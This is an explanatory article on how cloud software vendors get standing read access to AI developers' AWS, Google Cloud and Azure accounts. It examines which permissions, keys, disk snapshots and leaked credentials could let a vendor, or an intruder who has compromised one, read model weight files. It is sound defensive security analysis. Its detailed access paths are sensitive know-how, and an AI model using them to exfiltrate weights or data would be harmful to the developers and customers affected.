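# Software vendors' standing read access to AI developers' cloud accounts

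## How a vendor gets standing access to a customer's cloud account

Companies that use cloud computing rent computers, storage and networks from a provider, the largest of which are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They also buy software from outside vendors to watch their systems for faults, find waste in the monthly bill, look for security holes and analyse their data. Much of this software works only if the vendor can look inside the customer's cloud account. Customers usually allow this by creating a vendor role, an identity in their account that the vendor may use. The role gives the vendor standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, whether or not the vendor is using it.

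Praetorian, a security-testing company, wrote in *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* that nearly every firm with more than 100 employees had given a third party access to its infrastructure, and that most of Praetorian's own cloud customers used five or more vendors.

### Accounts, buckets and roles

An AWS account is a unit of billing and an access boundary. It has a twelve-digit number and holds what the customer creates in it, such as machines, databases and stored files. Identities in one account can do nothing in another unless the other account allows it. Large companies usually have many accounts, so that a mistake in one does not spread to the rest.

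Most files in a cloud account sit in object storage, which on AWS is a service named S3. S3 keeps files in named containers called buckets. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also files, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, usually split over a few dozen files. Training runs also save fresh copies of the weights so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. Developers that train on rented machines commonly keep these files in a bucket, though where the leading AI companies keep their most valuable models is mostly not public. S3 has no special category for weights, so a request to read a weights file is the same kind of request as one to read a log or a spreadsheet.

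AWS has two main kinds of identity, users and roles. A user belongs to one person or program and can have a long-lived key. A role has no password or key of its own, and others take it on temporarily. Every role has a trust policy, which lists who may use it, and a permissions policy, which lists what they may do with it. In AWS's *IAM tutorial* (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is the AWS service that handles identities), an administrator creates a role in one account so that developers from a second account can read and change the files in a single bucket. A developer who takes on the role can work with that bucket and nothing else in the account. While using the role, he also loses his usual permissions in his own account, because only one set of permissions applies at a time.

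### Onboarding on AWS, step by step

A vendor role works the same way, except that the party given access is an outside company. AWS's documentation illustrates this with an invented vendor, Example Corp, which a customer hires to monitor its account and keep costs down.

1. The vendor gives the customer its own AWS account number, a list of the permissions its product needs, and an external ID, a value unique to each customer that the vendor must present when it takes on that customer's role.
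2. The customer creates a role and enters the vendor's account number and the external ID in the trust policy.
3. The customer attaches a permissions policy, which sets the limit on everything the vendor can do afterwards. In AWS's example this policy gives Example Corp read-only access to all the resources in the account, although the job is to track spending.
4. The customer sends the vendor the role's full name, its Amazon Resource Name or ARN. No password or key changes hands.
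5. When the vendor needs access, it calls an AWS operation named AssumeRole and supplies the ARN and the external ID. If the request comes from the right account with the right values, AWS returns temporary credentials.

Customers seldom type all this by hand. *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024), from the monitoring vendor Datadog's research group, Datadog Security Labs, advises software companies to offer a one-click setup, in which a link opens the customer's own AWS console with a ready-made template that creates the role with both policies filled in. This prevents many errors, but it also means that the vendor drafts the terms of its own access and the customer only approves them. For this reason, *Keep Your IAM Users Close, Keep Your Third Parties Even Closer*, from the security company Tenable, tells customers never to accept a vendor's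 recommended policy without reviewing it and finding out why each part is there.

A typical trust policy is short. The notes after the double slashes are for the reader, since AWS does not accept comments in a policy.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",        // edition of the policy language
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {                // who may take on the role:
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:root"
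    },                            // the vendor's whole account
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",   // the one act this permits
    "Condition": {                // and only if the request
      "StringEquals": {           // carries this customer's ID
        "sts:ExternalId": "example-7f3c"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The trust policy specifies only who can enter the account. To see which buckets and files they can reach, a reader has to check the permissions policy.

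The trust policy alone doesn't give the vendor access. According to AWS's *AssumeRole* documentation, an administrator in the vendor's account must also allow an identity there to call AssumeRole on the customer's role. The customer controls the trust policy but can't see the vendor's permissions.

A successful call returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token. The vendor can use these to act in the customer's account, with the role's permissions, for a period called a session. The vendor can request a session with fewer permissions than the role has, but not more. It must also name the session, and the name appears in the customer's logs.

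In November, AWS (2025) announced temporary delegation, a newer route in which the customer approves a request and the vendor gets limited, temporary access to do the setup itself. Under AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* rules, that access lasts at most 12 hours and ends automatically. If the product needs to keep reading from the account, the vendor can use those hours to create an ordinary role, which remains after the temporary access ends. AWS requires the vendor to attach a permission boundary, which limits what the role can ever do, and the customer can inspect it before approving. The role is better bounded than the others, but it still gives the vendor standing access.

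### Why the credentials expire and the access does not

Credentials from AssumeRole last an hour by default. A vendor can request as little as 15 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the customer has set the role to permit it. When the credentials expire, the vendor's software calls AssumeRole again. The policy above does not expire, so a vendor that scans an account once a day for three years opens more than a thousand sessions after one approval.

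The expiry limits the damage if temporary credentials leak, for example into a log file, because they stop working within 12 hours at most, as Datadog Security Labs points out. It does little against an intruder who controls the vendor identity that requests the credentials. Praetorian notes that such an intruder can renew the session indefinitely, and suspects that some vendors do not realise this.

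Roles replaced a less secure arrangement in which the customer created a user for the vendor and handed over that user's access key. AWS warned its software partners that such a key works from any computer with an internet connection until the customer explicitly revokes it. A vendor with a thousand customers would be storing a thousand of these keys. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*, reported that Truffle Security had found over 9,000 AWS key pairs that were publicly accessible and still active. AWS now tells customers not to give a vendor a user with long-term credentials, though Tenable found that some vendors still supported the method.

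Praetorian objects that roles could make it easier for a vendor to keep quiet about a breach. A vendor that loses a database of customer keys has to tell every customer to replace them, but a vendor that loses control of its role could argue that the stolen sessions expired within the hour and that nobody needs to know. Praetorian gives no case of a vendor doing this, but the objection is a fair warning against taking too much comfort from the word "temporary". The main argument for roles still holds, because a role leaves no reusable customer key in the vendor's database to steal, and the customer can close the role without the vendor's help.

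Customers often leave a vendor's access open. Tenable and Praetorian both describe companies that try a product, decide against it and forget to delete the role. The vendor cannot delete it because the role belongs to the customer's account. The role is then dormant, meaning that it still works but the vendor no longer uses it.

### Trusting a whole account

According to AWS, an account ARN ending in "root" in the trust policy delegates authority to the vendor's account as a whole, just as the bare account number would. People can misread it as admitting only the root user, the all-powerful login that comes with every AWS account. An administrator on the vendor's side decides which of the vendor's users and roles may make the call. The customer has no say in that choice, and AWS does not tell the customer when it changes.

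AWS describes cross-account roles as usually trusting everyone in an account, and Datadog Security Labs says that most providers require this of their customers. The customer's exposure therefore depends on how well the vendor manages its own account. If the vendor runs its website, build servers and customer integrations in one account, an attacker who compromises any identity there with a general permission to call AssumeRole may be able to start trying to assume the customers' roles. Praetorian's testers often found that permission on services that didn't need it.

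If the vendor supports it, a customer can list a single vendor role in the trust policy instead of the vendor's whole account. This shuts out the stray build server, but not the vendor's own administrators, or an intruder with administrator powers, who can give themselves or anyone else access to the listed role. When a customer saves such a policy, AWS replaces the role's name with a hidden internal identifier. If the vendor deletes the role and recreates it under the same name, the new role has a different identifier and every customer's trust policy stops matching. Datadog Security Labs warns of this problem but still recommends that vendors consider the narrower form. Many vendors have evidently preferred to have customers list the whole account, which avoids the problem.

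### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

On Google Cloud, unlike on AWS, a "role" is a bundle of permissions, and a program's identity is a service account, which has an address like an email address. In the cleanest arrangement, the vendor creates a service account in its own project (Google's rough equivalent of an AWS account) and sends the customer the address. The customer grants that address a role on a whole project or on one bucket, and the vendor's software signs in as itself and reads the data. There is no step like AssumeRole, and the grant stays until someone deletes it, unless the customer has attached an end date. In a variant closer to the AWS pattern, the customer creates its own service account and lets the vendor's service account impersonate it with short-lived tokens. In the older method, the customer downloads a service-account key, a small file that proves the identity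 of a service account in its project, and uploads it to the vendor. By default the key has no expiry date, so it has the faults of a shared AWS key. A direct grant to an outside service account involves no customer key, so Praetorian overstated the case when it wrote that Google Cloud and Azure always tie outside access to a key or credential that the customer supplies.

On Azure, a company keeps its identities in a tenant, its private directory in Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. The vendor registers an application in its own tenant. When an administrator at the customer approves the application, Entra creates a service principal to represent it in the customer's tenant. The customer then gives the service principal a role such as Reader over a subscription (the billing unit that contains the resources) or something smaller. The vendor signs in with a secret or certificate that it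 keeps itself. Since one application commonly serves all of a vendor's customers, a thief who takes that secret can sign in to the tenant of every customer that has approved the application, with whatever rights each has given. Some vendors instead ask the customer to register the application and send them the secret, which is another form of key-sharing. Azure also offers delegated administration through Azure Lighthouse, which suits vendors whose staff manage a customer's systems day to day. The customer delegates a subscription or part of one to the vendor's tenant and lists the people, groups or applications there that receive each role. If the list includes a group, the vendor decides who belongs to it, much as an AWS vendor decides which of its identities can use a role that trusts its account's "root".

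### What a breach of the vendor opens up

On all three clouds, a customer's security therefore depends partly on the vendor's. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, describes how an intruder in October 2026 used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-platform vendor, to take on roles that Qubole's customers had created for it. The intruder did not have to break into each customer separately, because the customers' trust policies allowed requests from that account.

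If a vendor is breached, the intruder may be able to use the vendor's role to read data in the customer's account. For an AI developer, the worst case is that the intruder can read its model weight files. Whether the role allows this depends first on its permissions policy, and so on how much access the vendor asked for.

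## What each kind of vendor asks to read

AWS writes each action in a permissions policy as a service and an operation, such as `s3:GetObject`. Operations that only read usually begin with Describe, List or Get. Describe and List mostly return metadata, which is facts about a resource such as a machine's size or a file's name and date. Get can return settings or data. For example, `s3:GetBucketPolicy` returns a bucket's access rules, while `s3:GetObject` returns the contents of a file. A star stands for any ending, so `s3:Get*` allows both. A vendor that describes its access as "read-only" may mean that it reads only settings, or that it can read every file the customer has.

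Monitoring, cost and security products mostly need metadata, while data platforms need the files themselves. Vendors often request more access than their products need, partly because AWS offers ready-made policies, so they don't have to write their own list of permissions.

### The ready-made policies

A managed policy is a permissions policy that AWS writes and keeps up to date. Three of them recur in vendors' setup instructions.

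| Managed policy | List buckets | Read file contents | Read stored secrets | Decrypt (`kms:Decrypt`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | Yes | Yes, in every bucket | Yes from Parameter Store, no from Secrets Manager | No |
| SecurityAudit | Yes | No | Not from either store, but it shows secrets left in machine and function settings | No |
| ViewOnlyAccess | Yes | No | No | No |

The ReadOnlyAccess row is based on the policy's own text. The other two rows are based on shorter descriptions from AWS and vendors, so customers should check the current policy text before relying on them. In the last column, a missing `kms:Decrypt` stops a reader only if the customer has encrypted the files with a customer-managed key, whose access rules the customer sets. By default, S3 encrypts new files with a key it manages itself, and reading those files requires no decryption permission.

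AWS's reference page for the *ReadOnlyAccess* policy shows version 188, from July 2026, which has more than a thousand entries and applies them to every resource in the account. Two entries, `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*`, are enough to list every bucket and read every file. A separate statement allows read-only sessions on S3 Express, a faster kind of bucket that some teams use to feed data to training machines. The policy also covers database tables, logs, queued messages and source code in AWS's code-hosting service.

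ReadOnlyAccess also lets a vendor download container images, the packages in which companies ship software to their servers. Some teams put a model's weights in the same image as the program that runs the model, so a vendor who downloads the image gets the weights without reading from an S3 bucket. With the same policy, the vendor can read the records of SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, which include the S3 location of each trained model.

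ReadOnlyAccess lets a vendor see the names of secrets in Secrets Manager, AWS's main store for passwords and keys, but not their values. It gives access only to the settings of the shared file systems that training clusters often use, so a vendor with this policy alone can't read weights stored only there.

AWS has published 188 versions of the policy since February 2015, or about 16 a year. Between version 185, on 18 May 2026, and version 188, on 21 July, it added the settings of a new service, S3 Files. AWS notes that an update applies to every user, group and role that has the policy, and is most likely when AWS launches a service. The new permissions take effect without the customer's approval, which is partly why Datadog Security Labs advises vendors to avoid managed policies.

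SecurityAudit, which AWS meant for software that checks how an account is configured, is narrower. Descriptions of the policy agree that it does not let its holder read files in buckets. It does let its holder read settings, and engineers leave secrets in them. According to Datadog Security Labs, the holder can read the user data of every virtual machine, a block of text that usually contains a start-up script. SecurityAudit also exposes the environment variables of every Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand). Trestman, on a personal site, adds the templates that engineers use to create resources in bulk. Data Theorem's *Overview of AWS SecurityAudit Role*, written for that security vendor's customers, is therefore wrong to say that the role "cannot read any data". A serving machine's start-up script may well contain the token that the machine uses to download a model,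 in which case a vendor who cannot open the bucket could still read a credential that opens it.

ViewOnlyAccess is the most cautious of the three. AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, recommends it for listing and describing resources "without data read permissions".

### Observability

Observability products collect measurements and logs from a customer's systems, draw graphs and alert engineers when something breaks. An AI developer might use one to see how busy its graphics processors (GPUs) are, or to learn that a training run has stopped.

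On machines that the customer runs, the customer can install an agent, a small program that sends measurements to the vendor, so the vendor needs no role. For services that AWS runs, such as managed databases, the vendor uses its role to fetch measurements from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. It also reads the names and labels of resources so that the graphs make sense. The vendor doesn't need to open the customer's files for any of this, except when it collects logs that several AWS services deliver as files in a bucket. It then needs to read that bucket.

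Wiz's *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access to all their cloud*, written after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, reported that New Relic, a large observability vendor, recommended ReadOnlyAccess because it was easy to deploy. Wiz compared this access with the permissions that New Relic listed for each of its integrations and concluded that the product needed only metadata. New Relic had also published instructions for a narrower policy, but most customers kept the default, ReadOnlyAccess, which was also the default for a quarter of the vendors in the study. New Relic may have changed its setup since then. Wiz has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that flags such roles, but a customer can repeat the comparison for any vendor that documents what each feature reads.

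Observability vendors have a practical reason to prefer ReadOnlyAccess. They support dozens of AWS services, and each new one needs new permissions. With a hand-written policy, every customer has to update the role before the new graphs appear. AWS updates ReadOnlyAccess automatically, so the graphs appear without any action from the customer, but the customer also doesn't get to decide whether to grant the new permissions.

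In a 2024 copy of its setup instructions, VMware, an infrastructure-software company, also requires customers to grant more access than its product needs. The role must have SecurityAudit, although VMware lists the minimum for the product to work as `ec2:Describe*` and `autoscaling:Describe*`. Even that minimum covers more than metadata, because `ec2:Describe*` includes `ec2:DescribeInstanceAttribute`, the operation that returns start-up scripts.

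### Cost management

Cost-management products look for waste, such as unused machines, oversized disks and unclaimed discounts. They need to read spending figures, which AWS provides through Cost Explorer, and data on which machines exist and how busy they are.

Cost vendors usually need to read some file contents too. AWS can write a detailed bill as a set of files in a bucket that the customer chooses, and the vendor reads the bill from there. It therefore has a good reason to ask for `s3:GetObject`, but only on that bucket. Cloudaware, a cloud-management vendor, gives customers a role template in which they fill in the names of the billing bucket and the bucket that holds CloudTrail logs, AWS's record of activity in the account.

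A policy for a cost product could look like this invented example. The notes after the slashes are again for the reader only.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ce:Get*",                  // spending figures
        "cloudwatch:GetMetricData", // how busy machines are
        "ec2:DescribeInstances",    // which machines exist
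        "ec2:DescribeVolumes"       // which disks exist
      ],
      "Resource": "*"               // anywhere in the account
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",     // file contents, but only
      "Resource":                   // in the billing bucket
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-billing-reports/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy's last line determines whether the vendor can read model weights. If someone replaces the bucket's name with a star, the vendor can request any file in the account. The policy also lists `ec2:DescribeInstances` by its full name, so it doesn't give the vendor access to start-up scripts.

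AWS has separate managed policies for billing, such as AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess, but they cover too little for most cost vendors, who also want to know whether the machines on the bill are being used. Billing data is itself sensitive, since an AI developer's bill shows roughly how many GPU machines it rents and when it began a large training run.

Some products also act on what they find, for example by moving work to cheaper machines. Spot, whose platform starts and manages machines for its customers, asked for more than 100 permissions by default when Wiz examined it. One of them was `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which lets its holder add permissions to any role, including its own. A vendor with that permission can give itself access to any bucket, including those the original policy left out. Wiz accepted that a platform like Spot may need wide powers to create resources, and recommended that customers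 limit `iam:PutRolePolicy` to roles they have tagged for the purpose. Spot had published a guide to restricting its policy, but most customers had not changed the default.

### Security scanning

Security scanners check an account for mistakes, such as a bucket open to the public or a role with too many permissions. A scanner has to look at every service the customer uses, so a long list of permissions is normal, but almost all of them should be for reading settings.

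AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* lists 403 permissions for the company's scanner, with a reason for each. AccuKnox says the scanner cannot download data and never reads the contents of stored files. A customer can check most of that claim by looking in the policy for `s3:GetObject` or a pattern that includes it, such as `s3:Get*`. OX Security asks in its *AWS OX Integration Policy* for ViewOnlyAccess, SecurityAudit and a further policy that the customer pastes in.

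The security vendor Astra asks for much broader access than AccuKnox, though its list has only two entries and AccuKnox's has 403. Astra's guide to creating a "security auditor role" tells customers to attach both the SecurityAudit and ReadOnlyAccess policies. ReadOnlyAccess lets Astra read every file in every bucket, which a check of settings doesn't require. The steps also create an IAM user instead of a role, which is an older and less secure arrangement.

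Scanners also look inside container images for outdated software with known security flaws. Pothamsetty's *Transilience Role Details on Security Audit (Read), ECR (Read)* describes a role with eight policies, none of which allows changes. One is SecurityAudit. Another lets the vendor, Transilience, log in to the customer's image store and read the images, as well as the access rules and other settings of the customer's storage buckets. The role is read-only, as described, but it can still read any model weights the customer has packed into an image.

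Other scanners search files for personal data, such as customers' names and card numbers. They have to read file contents, so a customer who points one at the whole account also lets it read the model weights. Datadog Security Labs advises vendors to divide their software into parts and have each part request a session with only the permissions it uses. The part that tracks spending, for example, would then have no access to files. This limits what a break-in to one part can expose, but the customer can't enforce the limits because the vendor chooses which permissions each session requests.

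### Scanning a copy of the disk

Many security vendors, including Wiz and Orca Security, offer to scan machines without installing anything. The scanner copies a machine's disk and reads the copy. On AWS, a virtual machine's disk is usually a volume in the Elastic Block Store (EBS), and the copy is a snapshot, which records the volume as it was at one moment.

1. The scanner lists the customer's machines and their disks. `ec2:Describe*` is enough for this.
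2. It creates a snapshot of each disk, which takes `ec2:CreateSnapshot`.
3. It shares the snapshot with the vendor's own AWS account, which takes `ec2:ModifySnapshotAttribute`. In some versions of the product, a temporary machine inside the customer's account does the reading instead, and the copy stays there.
4. If the disk is encrypted, the scanner also needs permission to use the key. AWS does not allow anyone to share a snapshot that uses the account's default EBS key, so the scanner first makes a second copy under a different key.
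5. A scanning machine opens the copy as a disk and looks for outdated software, malware and stray passwords.
6. The scanner deletes the snapshot, which takes `ec2:DeleteSnapshot`.

Vendors often describe disk scanning as read-only, and the scanner changes nothing on the machine itself. But the role needs permission to create, share and delete snapshots. The May 2026 text of ReadOnlyAccess includes none of these permissions, so a vendor that scans disks has to request them separately.

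Customers have good reasons to accept snapshot scanning. A security agent protects only the machines it is installed on, and forgotten machines often have old software. Snapshot scanning finds those too, without slowing them down.

The permission to share snapshots carries the most risk because, unless the customer restricts it, the role can share a snapshot with any AWS account, not only the vendor's. Anyone who gained control of the role could send copies of the customer's disks elsewhere.

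For an AI developer, the disks that matter most are on the serving machines, which run a finished model and answer users' requests. These machines usually download the model's weights from a bucket when they start and keep a local copy so they can restart quickly. The download library from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, saves models by default to a folder in the user's home directory. On an ordinary cloud machine, that folder is on the main EBS disk, so a snapshot copies the weights along with everything else on the disk, even though a scanner looking for outdated software doesn't need them.

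A customer's rule may shut every vendor out of the bucket, but it has no effect on the copy on the disk.

Disk scanning can miss some cached copies of the weights. EBS snapshots leave out shared file systems, weights that a machine loads straight into memory, and the fast drives often built into large GPU servers, which AWS calls instance store. Whether a scan reaches the weights can therefore depend on a folder setting that an engineer chose for speed.

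### Data platforms

Data platforms store, combine and analyse large amounts of information. Companies use them to run reports, prepare datasets and, increasingly, train models. Snowflake and Databricks are two of the best known. Qubole, the vendor in the October 2026 intrusion, is also a data platform.

A data platform, unlike a monitoring product, has to read the customer's files. If the files stay in the customer's bucket, the customer creates a role that lets the platform list and read them. If the platform also saves results there, the role needs permission to write and usually to delete. Snowflake, for example, needs only read permissions to load data from a bucket, but also needs write permissions to export data to it. Databricks commonly uses two roles, one to start machines in the customer's account and one to reach the storage.

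A data platform's storage role normally names particular buckets, sometimes a single folder, so it may not be able to list the rest of the account. Within those buckets, it can do almost everything. A monitoring role with ViewOnlyAccess covers the whole account but cannot open any files. Ranking vendors by how much of the account they can see would therefore wrongly place the monitoring vendor above the data platform.

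A customer can keep a cost vendor from reading its encrypted files by not letting the vendor use the key. But a data platform needs the key to do its job, so the customer has to let the platform use it, and the vendor role then reads the files unencrypted.

Write access to a bucket of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) adds a separate risk, because someone with that access can replace or delete them. Keeping old versions helps with recovery, provided that the same role can't delete those too.

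This access can include model weights if the customer stores them in the same bucket as the data the vendor reads. A platform that reads sales records from a separate bucket can't read the weights. But teams that prepare training data on the platform often save the trained model next to the data, because the same people run both jobs and the existing role already has the permissions they need. The vendor can't warn them about this in its documentation because it doesn't know what else the customer stores there.

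### Labelling, experiment tracking and managed training

AI developers also buy data-labelling products, which few other companies need. Data-labelling companies provide software, and often workers, to mark up examples for training, for instance by rating a model's answers. Labelbox lets customers keep the examples in their own bucket and create a role that can read them. Labelbox uses the role to make a temporary link to each example, and the labeller's browser loads the example through that link. The product needs only the examples, so a customer can limit the role to them by keeping nothing else in the bucket.

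Experiment trackers record the settings and results of each training run. Weights & Biases, a widely used tracker, also lets teams save files from a run, including model checkpoints. By default these files go into the vendor's own storage, so the vendor holds the weights without having a role in the customer's account. Customers can instead keep the files in their own bucket and give Weights & Biases access to it, typically through a resource policy, which attaches the access rules to the bucket itself. An inventory that lists only roles would miss this access. A team can also record only a checkpoint's location, without saving the file to the tracker.

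Managed-training companies run the training on their own machines. Their service requires them to read the dataset and write the finished weights. If the weights go to the customer's bucket, the vendor role needs write access there, and also read access if the run must resume from an earlier checkpoint.

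## When a read role can reach model weights

A vendor role with `s3:Get*` on every bucket can read most files in an account, but not always all. Before releasing a file, AWS checks the role's permissions policy, the rules the customer has attached to the bucket and to its accounts, and sometimes the rules on an encryption key. To find out which vendors can read its model weights, a developer has to go through the same checks for each copy.

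### What AWS checks

AWS refuses every request by default, so a policy has to allow it. AWS (2025) gives the order in which it evaluates policies in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres in the EU. When a vendor role requests a file from a bucket in the same account, the checks run as follows.

1. AWS looks through every policy that applies to the request for a statement that denies it. One such statement, called an explicit deny, ends the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
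2. It checks the organisation-wide limits. Companies with many accounts usually group them into an organisation, where they can set two kinds of limit. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the identities in the accounts can do. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do with the resources in them.
3. It checks whether the bucket's resource policy, if there is one, allows the request.
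4. It checks whether the role's permissions policy allows the request.
5. It checks any further limits on the role, such as a permission boundary or the narrower permissions that a vendor can request for a session.
6. If the file uses a key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the role also needs permission to decrypt with that key. AWS covers this check separately, in its guide to encrypting S3 files with KMS.

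Service control policies (SCPs) and resource control policies (RCPs) only take permissions away. According to AWS's general documentation, a request to a bucket without its own policy succeeds only if the role's policy, the SCP and the RCP all allow it. An SCP covers a vendor role because the role belongs to the customer's account, even though outsiders use it. It does not cover a vendor that uses its own account to read a bucket through the bucket's resource policy, as some experiment trackers do. An RCP covers both kinds of access.

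Within one account, a request needs an allow from either the bucket's policy or the role's policy, not both, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025). The page gives the example of a bucket whose policy allows a user named Carlos full access, and describes that policy as specifying that only Carlos can access the bucket. By the page's own rule that is wrong. The policy contains no deny, so any other identity in the account whose own permissions cover the bucket can use it too.

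A vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess can read model weights even if the bucket policy allows the developer's training team and lists nobody else, because the role's own policy grants the access. An AI developer could easily miss this. To keep the vendor out, the developer has to add an explicit deny to the bucket policy or remove the permission from the role.

Permission boundaries also have a gap. If a bucket policy grants access to a specific role session by its full name, the boundary blocks that access only if it contains an explicit deny. Few customers are likely to write such a policy for a vendor, because the vendor's software chooses its own session names. But a developer that relies on a boundary to protect its weights should include an explicit deny for the weights bucket, since leaving the bucket out of the boundary may not be enough.

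### Why encryption often does not help

S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since 5 January 2023, so a developer can truthfully say that its weights are encrypted. This protects the files if someone steals a disk from an AWS data centre, but not from a vendor role that has permission to read them, because S3 decrypts each file before sending it. For a caller with permission, according to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, "there is no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". The temporary links that labelling products give to browsers also work the same way for encrypted and unencrypted files.

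The protection encryption adds depends on which key S3 uses. Reading files encrypted under S3's default keys requires no decryption permission. An identity with only AWS's managed policy *AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess*, which contains no KMS permissions, can therefore read any of these files unless another rule denies it.

A customer can choose KMS encryption instead. If it does not specify its own key, S3 uses one named `aws/s3`, which AWS creates and manages in the customer's account. Reading a file under this key requires `kms:Decrypt`. ReadOnlyAccess lacks that permission, but the key's own policy grants it to everyone in the account who goes through S3. AWS publishes the policy of the equivalent key for EBS disks as an example. That policy allows all AWS identities to decrypt if they belong to the customer's account and the request comes through the disk service. The policy for `aws/s3`, which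 the data company CloudQuery reproduces, follows the same pattern for S3. Customers cannot change it.

When weights are encrypted with a customer-managed key, a role can read them only if it has `kms:Decrypt` permission on that key. S3 encrypts the weights file with a data key and stores a copy of the data key, encrypted by KMS, beside the file. When someone requests the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS. If the caller has permission, KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to S3, which uses it to decrypt the file. Otherwise, the request fails and the caller doesn't receive even the encrypted file.

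The standard policy on a new customer-managed key allows every KMS action to the account's "root" ARN, but AWS's *Default key policy* explains that this statement gives no user or role permission to use the key. It only lets the account's administrators grant that permission through ordinary permissions policies. A vendor role with only ReadOnlyAccess therefore cannot decrypt files encrypted with that key. In a demonstration on its security blog, AWS changed only a key's policy, removing a role from it, and programs using that role could no longer read the files in the bucket.

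A vendor role can still get through this barrier if someone gives it the key permission for another reason.

- The AWS console asks the person creating a key to select its users, and the list can include roles and whole outside accounts. An administrator who adds the vendor role to fix an error message in the vendor's product also lets it decrypt the weights, if they use the same key.
- A disk scanner needs key permissions to read encrypted disks. If the customer grants `kms:Decrypt` on all keys, the scanner's role can also decrypt files in buckets it has permission to read. The customer can prevent this by limiting the grant to particular keys, or to requests that come through the disk service.
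- Key administrators cannot use a key under the standard policy, but they can edit the policy and add themselves. A role that can change key policies can therefore give itself access.

Wiz advised customers to encrypt data wherever possible, because a reader then needs additional KMS permissions. This is true only of customer-managed keys, not of the two kinds of key that AWS manages. Checking only whether a developer encrypts its weights therefore doesn't show whether a reader needs those permissions.

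The customer can also send its own encryption key with every request, so that a vendor role without the key cannot read the file. AWS turned this option off by default for new buckets in April 2026, so few developers will be using it unintentionally.

### The boundary between accounts

The rules are stricter across accounts. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two evaluations, one in the account that holds the identity and one in the account that holds the resource, and both must allow the request. In AWS's example, a developer's role in one account has permission for every file operation on a bucket in another account. The bucket's policy grants him permission to read and write files but not to delete them, so he cannot delete anything. If the role and the bucket were in the same account, his own permissions would be enough.

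If a bucket has no policy, a role with broad read permissions can therefore read it only if both are in the same account. A developer that keeps its weights in an account without vendor roles prevents those roles from reading them, without having to write any rules.

The vendor starts in its own cloud account, but once it assumes its role in the customer's account, its requests for files there count as same-account requests. A bucket policy that refuses outside accounts therefore won't block them.

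The same thing happens when one of the developer's accounts trusts another. Teams often want to share a bucket with colleagues elsewhere in the company, and the easiest way is to allow the colleagues' whole account, as this invented bucket policy does.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {               // who may read:
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:root"
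    },                           // the whole research account
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",    // file contents
    "Resource":                  // every file in the bucket
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/*"
  }]
}
```

Each identity in the research account still needs permission in its own policy. A vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess has that permission, because `"Resource": "*"` includes buckets in other accounts. The vendor can then read the checkpoints without a role in the account that stores them. Some companies let every account in their organisation read a shared bucket. This also covers the vendor roles in those accounts, because those roles belong to the organisation too.

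AWS says customers can't share files with another account if the files are encrypted with an AWS-managed KMS key. CloudQuery tested this with a role that had all the necessary S3 permissions in both accounts, and the request failed because of the key. With a customer-managed key, sharing works only if the key's policy allows the reader and the reader's own policy covers both the bucket and the key, according to an AWS troubleshooting guide.

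| Key that encrypts the file | Vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess, same account | Vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess, other account that the bucket allows |
|---|---|---|
| S3's own key (the default) | Can read | Can read |
| AWS-managed KMS key, `aws/s3` | Can read | Cannot read |
| Customer-managed key, standard policy | Cannot read | Cannot read |

The table assumes that no policy contains an explicit deny and that nobody has given the role extra key permissions.

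### Credentials for a second identity

A vendor role that cannot read the weights may be able to read a password or key belonging to an identity that can. When someone uses that credential, AWS checks the second identity's permissions, so a deny aimed at the vendor role doesn't block the request, and neither does a customer-managed key that leaves the vendor role out. If the second identity has access to the weights in another account, keeping them in that account doesn't protect them either.

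ReadOnlyAccess lets a vendor look for such credentials in several places besides the start-up scripts and templates already described. Many companies run programs in containers on a service called ECS, and engineers can type values, including access keys, into a container's settings. The May 2026 text of the policy includes `ecs:Describe*`, which lets a vendor read those settings, and `codebuild:BatchGet*`, which lets it read the settings of the jobs that build a company's software. Build jobs often need credentials to fetch or publish files.

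Customers who avoid ReadOnlyAccess and attach smaller managed policies can run into the same problem. AWS's read-only policy for Lambda includes `lambda:Get*`, which covers a function's settings and a temporary link to its code. AmazonSSMReadOnlyAccess allows `ssm:Get*` on every resource, including the values in Parameter Store, where many teams keep passwords. Parameter Store can encrypt a value, but its default key works like `aws/s3`, so anyone in the account with permission to read the value gets it decrypted.

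In November 2025, AWS added a managed policy named AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, which lets its holder retrieve and decrypt secrets stored in Secrets Manager. AWS designed it for programs that need their own passwords. A customer that attached it to a vendor role because of the name would let the vendor read the customer's secrets, which the ReadOnlyAccess policy does not allow.

AWS treats some read operations as dangerous. Under its *Policy evaluation guidelines*, software partners may allow actions that return secrets or credentials only on specified resources or on resources with particular tags. One of the guidelines' examples is `glue:GetConnection`, which can return a database password. AWS does not impose this rule on the policies that customers attach to ordinary vendor roles.

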